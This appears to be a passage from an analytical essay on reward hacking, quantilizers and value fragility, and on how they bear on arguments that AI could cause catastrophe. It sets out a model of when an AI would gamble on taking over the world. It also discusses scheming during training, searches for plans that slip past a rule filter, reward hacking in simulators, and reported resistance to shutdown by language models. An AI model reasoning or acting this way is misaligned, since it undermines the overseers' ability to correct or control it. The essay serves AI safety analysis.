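### Staying close to familiar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues found that small changes also accumulated in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward was the patient's health, while the proxy put more weight on saving money on insulin. An agent could stay close to the base policy in each decision, giving only slightly less insulin, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalize changes in how often the agent encounters each situation, not just changes in how it acts there. They prove that penalties on actions alone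 generally can't guarantee any minimum improvement in the true reward.

Besides the traffic and pandemic simulators, they tested this idea on the diabetes simulator, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

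| | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tried |

The difference was most striking in the diabetes experiment, where the usual penalty on actions barely got the agent back to the base policy's performance, while the penalty on situations achieved most of the possible improvement. For the chatbot, each response is a single choice, so the two penalties are equivalent and the small difference in results comes from the type of divergence used. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on that model directly because they found that enough optimization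 could exploit it too.

Their definition of reward hacking requires a correlated proxy and a result worse than the base policy's. The first requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Under the second, an agent that does no worse than the base policy isn't reward hacking, even if its regret is large, as in the pandemic simulator.

Their lower bound on true improvement also suggests how selective a quantilizer can be while still guaranteeing improvement. For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 with true reward. The top 1 per cent score an average of 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, well short of the 4.3 needed to guarantee any improvement under the bound. Keeping about the top 20 per cent gives the strongest guarantee, an improvement of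 at least 0.59 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.99, the best fraction is about 3 per cent and the guaranteed improvement is 1.48 standard deviations.

These are worst-case figures, and if the errors were less harmful, it would be better to be more selective. But the designer has to know the correlation, which depends on the true reward.

### Even a very poor proxy can help a little

A perfect optimizer may need a proxy that contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a more hopeful result for constrained agents, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The constrained agent balances its expected proxy reward, multiplied by λ, against its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a baseline. This baseline is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward.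 At λ = 0 the agent follows the baseline, and a higher λ means more optimization pressure.

Theorem 3 assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that certain baseline policies are truly better than others. Under these assumptions, for any information limit above zero, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero make the agent do better than the baseline on average.

The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise. It equals η times the true reward plus an independent bell-shaped error for each outcome, and a small enough η keeps its information below any limit. The agent shifts probability toward high-scoring policies in the same way as the Boltzmann optimizer, with λ as its optimizing power. At first the noise makes good and bad policies more likely equally often, so it has no effect on the average true reward. The average therefore starts to rise at a rate of

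η × the average variance of true reward across the baseline policies

If η is 0.01 and the standard deviation of true reward is 0.1, the rate is only 0.0001 per unit of λ. The theorem shows only that some λ works for this kind of proxy, not which λ to use or how large the gain can get.

For a general proxy, the same calculation gives the average covariance between proxy and true reward across the baseline policies. Slight optimization therefore increases true reward if the two tend to rise together there, a condition similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues require. If they tend to move in opposite directions, optimization reduces true reward from the start.

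### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", which means stopping the agent when things get worse. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true utility may fall from the start. It also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting AI systems to accept shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

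The rule works best when decline is gradual and visible. In the spike example, expected true utility peaks at a power of about 150 and then falls. At a power of 400, about 95 per cent of outcomes are still almost perfect and the other 5 per cent are almost worthless, so someone who saw only a few outcomes would probably notice nothing wrong. If a worthless outcome were irreversible, they would notice the problem too late to fix it.

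Neth compares his proposal to early stopping, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest for reinforcement learning. The robot that divides an hour between cleaning and cooking shows how a designer could stop optimization in time without observing true utility. Suppose the designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and true utility is at most 23 degrees. While the robot is filling its hour, it moves in the direction of the proxy, so true utility must rise. Once the hour is full, the robot can only trade cooking for cleaning, a direction about 79 degrees from the proxy. True utility could be up to 102 degrees from that direction, so continuing might lower true utility. If the robot stops there, it keeps a true utility of 2.4 instead of ending at 2.

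If the proxy was right, stopping early means the robot achieves 2.6 when it could have achieved 3. The designer also needs a reliable limit on the angle, which is another claim about how wrong the proxy can be.

### What safety costs

The cap on rare disasters also applies to rare successes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that an agent that takes a single sample from the actions of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems. If one in a billion of the plans people might produce would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10-million chance of choosing such a plan. For an even chance, q would have to be at most two in a billion, and the cap would then guarantee no protection against a disaster with a base probability of one in a million. Asking a language model to imitate an extremely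 capable person would improve its plans, but it would also change the base distribution, so the safety of the new distribution would need to be checked.

Limited optimization may also fail to solve the main problem that value fragility describes. Unless human values are satiable, an agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour might cause no disaster but still forgo nearly all the attainable value.

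Developers will be tempted to optimize harder. The post *explained simply quantilizers* presents the adjustable fraction, q, as an advantage because people can set it to suit their tolerance for risk. But if proxy scores follow a bell curve, reducing q from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the average score from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while allowing ten times as much harm. Developers would see the higher score at once but might not notice the extra risk for years, and a developer who refuses that risk could lose business to one who accepts it. Neth expects optimization pressure on AI systems to increase if computing power keeps growing, and notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimizing even when a proxy is failing.

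Choosing q responsibly requires estimating how often the base distribution leads to disaster. Being 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million would require observing about three million independent decisions without a disaster. That may be feasible for short chatbot answers, but nobody has such a record for decisions that could shape the whole future.

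## What do the two claims add to the case that AI would be catastrophic?

The worst outcomes that people fear from AI involve a system that nobody limits, because it has taken control of the world. Carlsmith separates three places where value fragility might support that fear:

- what a superintelligence does with the world after taking over
- whether it has a reason to take over when doing so is very easy
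- whether it has a reason to take over when the attempt could well fail

He thinks fragility is central to what happens after a takeover, because it is the main theoretical reason to expect a future that people would find worthless. Fragility makes no difference to the motive for an easy takeover, but it can matter a great deal to the motive for a hard one, though only if further conditions hold.

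### When is a takeover worth attempting?

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at F, and the best future it can get without a takeover at h. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p + (1 − p)F. The AI therefore prefers to try if

p > (h − F)/(1 − F)

| Value to the AI of a future run by people (h) | Value to the AI of a failed attempt (F) | Chance of success it needs |
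|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | −1 | 50.5% |

An AI that is 99.9 per cent sure of success will try to take over in every row of the table. Even if people would give it 99 per cent of what it wants, it can get the last 1 per cent at almost no risk. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies to an AI with exactly the right values, since power would help it do good. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a *sovereign* and describes it as optimizing the galaxies without letting anyone stop it. Fragility determines whether people would like the result. An AI might still decline an easy takeover if it objected to taking power as such, for instance because it cared about fairness or pluralism.

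If the chance of success is only 20 per cent, the decision depends on h, the value to the AI of a future run by people. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay was about the reverse, the value to people of an AI's ideal future. If value fragility holds in both directions, each side may see the other's victory as the loss of nearly everything, which would give the AI a reason to gamble despite the low odds.

But h is low only if people later optimize the future very hard and the AI's goals extend that far ahead. An AI whose main goal is to finish this week's task loses nothing if people reshape the galaxies a million years later. A successful takeover may also be worth less than 1 to the AI. If it needs a hundred AIs with different values, and they split the universe equally, success may be worth only 0.01 to each. A human-run future worth 0.02 would then be better for each of them than a takeover that was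 certain to succeed.

People can also raise h on purpose. If they credibly promise an AI a tenth of all resources, and its utility is proportional to resources, a takeover looks attractive to it only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Carlsmith suggests exploring commitments of this kind whether or not value fragility is true, because any party that expects to lose everything has a reason to fight.

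Many people also expect fragility to matter less if power stays divided among many agents. Carlsmith shares some of that intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If one agent would fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples, splitting the universe between them doesn't help someone who values neither.

### No place for flourishing people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known recent case for catastrophe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the argument has three premises:

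1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and get what it wants most.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, yet they ended up wanting ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mature preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training as these wants were from natural selection.

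The second premise resembles value fragility, but it doesn't require the AI's values to be close to ours. A supplement to the book, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers an AI that wants to discover truths. Keeping people around would not be the best way to maximize truth, whatever measure of it the AI used. Even if the AI wanted the sort of truths that people tend to express, it could find a more efficient source than human conversation. So an AI has to care about people directly to keep them alive and well.

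An AI with many drives might not care about people even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that caring in the right way is a narrow target, and they don't expect AIs to adopt preferences from every concept in their training data. An AI with modest wants is not necessarily safe either. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another supplement, describes one that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It starts on Earth, and if it doesn't care about people at all, it may make the planet uninhabitable.

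The efficiency argument is convincing for goals that have nothing to do with people, but weaker for goals that include them. In the logarithmic budget, an agent that gives flourishing people 1 per cent of the total weight devotes 1 per cent of its resources to them, even if they are useless for its other aims. Much therefore depends on whether training produces agents that give people no weight at all, which the efficiency argument can't establish.

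The book seems to rely on counting possible goals. It describes imaginary aliens who care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests. Most other species wouldn't choose homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. Similarly, it argues, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people. In the *IABIED misc discussion thread* (the letters abbreviate the book's title), one participant grants that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but says this isn't enough to conclude that developers will miss. Another objects that treating all possibilities as equally likely is only one way of assigning them probabilities, and not a realistic one. Carlsmith similarly points out that a gun can shoot at many targets, but people can still aim it.

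The book also compares its prediction to expecting a lottery ticket to lose, but training, unlike a lottery draw, is not random. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a sympathetic but critical review in The Argument, concludes that the book proves a fair bit less than it claims.

### Does an AI need exactly the right values?

Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his reply, isn't sure that AIs will have strange drives. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early in training. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But he finds strange drives plausible enough to ask what would follow from them.

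For the sake of argument, he also accepts value fragility for long-term goals, except those that give real weight to something exactly right. He objects that nobody needs to build an AI that could safely be given the whole future. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject *rogue* options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. An AI that lets people correct it is *corrigible*.

Carlsmith thinks corrigibility depends mostly on how an AI judges actions, not on which final outcome it likes best. He imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. He compares this to recognizing cats in new photographs, where an odd concept of a cat is much less likely to cause errors than in a search for the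 most cat-like image.

Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the fragility of value from the *fragility of corrigibility*. Corrigibility would be fragile if slightly different criteria for choosing actions, which produce identical behaviour in training, probably led to a catastrophic grab for power later. He says he hasn't seen a good argument for this. Any such argument would have to explain why machine learning systems often generalize fairly well to unfamiliar inputs.

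I think this is a good answer to the claim that *any* flaw in an AI's values is fatal. But a rule used as a filter can still come under heavy optimization if the AI looks for ways past it. Suppose one dishonest plan in 1,000 counts as schmonest. An AI that considers a single dishonest plan will almost always reject it. If it searches through 10,000 independent dishonest plans for a profitable one, about ten will pass the filter, and at least one almost certainly will.

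Carlsmith calls this problem *nearest unblocked neighbor*. He also worries about how much weight to give the rules, since an AI might break a weak rule when enough is at stake and become useless if a rule is too strong. His remedies include limiting AIs' options for going rogue and giving many AIs only short-term tasks. He thinks a company that wants an AI to make money over ten years will still have to solve the problem. He considers the problem separate from the book's point about strange preferences because it exists for any ambitious goal, good or bad.

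*Foom and doom 2* objects that an AI that merely refuses to commit murder itself doesn't necessarily have a reason to build successors that also refuse, whereas an AI that wants more human lives has a reason to build successors that want the same. An instruction not to build unsafe successors might help, but the AI could search that rule for gaps too.

Carlsmith concludes that relying on superintelligences with strange motivations would be extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people can test and restrict, and which could help with later safety research.

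### Would another person's ideal future be any better?

If small differences in values are ruinous, they should be ruinous between people too, as the example of classical and negative utilitarians suggested. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of the network but end in opposite corners.

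Soares expects an AI's final goals to depend on how a messy mind resolves its internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values that fit familiar cases and go wrong elsewhere. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too, and that reality doesn't correct human values either. The same reasoning, taken far enough, would make you distrust your future self, who might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he thinks anyone who uses the general argument has to explain why it doesn't lead there.

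One possible answer is that people would agree after enough reflection. A contributor to *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that idealizing one person's values would lead to the same result as idealizing everyone's. That person's selfish wants would soon be satisfied, leaving nearly all of the universe for others, and they would probably choose to take everyone's values into account anyway. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis.

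In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) raises a similar objection to the book. He takes it to argue that we can predict little from a mind's training about what it will later want, and that few possible minds feel joy or hold anything of value. He replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants whose values change through culture or natural selection, not just to AIs. He also doubts that joy is rare, that we can predict nothing about later preferences from training, and that people will lose all influence early on.

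In the comments on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, someone who appears to be one of the book's authors compared values to an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by a knowledgeable engineer might not. This is a fair answer, but Hanson asked whether informed changes are easier to make in human descendants than in AIs.

Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, argued that people's taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and new products can set off those detectors. If training errors follow similar patterns, developers might be able to anticipate them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in this way. He thought we might be able to use the theory to predict that failures are likely, but not which ones.

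How much you would lose from an AI takeover also depends on how fragile value is between people. Suppose you value your own ideal future at 1 and an AI's at 0. If you value a stranger's ideal future at 0.8, it matters enormously whether the stranger or the AI controls the universe. If fragility is so strong that you value the stranger's future at only 0.01, you lose little when the AI takes the stranger's place. The usual case for catastrophe therefore depends on people valuing one another's ideal futures much more than they value an AI's.

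This comparison covers only what happens to the rest of the universe. Killing everyone alive would be a catastrophe even if the AI that did it later built something good. A utilitarian with enough power might also, in theory, kill people to use their atoms for more efficient forms of pleasure.

### Fragility is not a forecast

A *scheming* AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The counting argument for scheming is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do this, so most of the goals that could produce good behaviour in training belong to schemers, and training is therefore likely to produce one. Turner, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have criticized counting arguments of this general kind, while Evan Hubinger has defended a version of them. The argument is about which goals training will probably produce, whereas value fragility and extremal Goodhart are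 about what happens once an AI has a goal and optimizes it. These are separate questions, because an AI could scheme for a goal whose ideal future people would like, or have a ruinous goal and never scheme.

The case for a high probability of catastrophe needs a premise about training as well as one about fragility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of takeovers by AIs with wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless future. If training produces such an AI 10 per cent of the time, and it manages to take over half the time, the chance of this kind of catastrophe is about 5 per cent. If training produces such an AI 90 per cent of the time, and it manages to take over 90 per cent of the time, the chance is about 77 per cent, even though the assumption about fragility is the same.

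Most of the case can even rest on the premise about training alone. If training produces goals that are nowhere near human values, it doesn't matter whether a near miss would have been harmless. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis" because current technology is unlikely to get that close. He expects an AI to learn parts of its utility function roughly right for familiar cases, but to find the maximum somewhere very different from where its developers hoped. That worry is closer to extremal Goodhart than to his old examples of a single missing value. Proving that most small errors are harmless therefore doesn't answer the book, unless one can also show that training will make only small errors.
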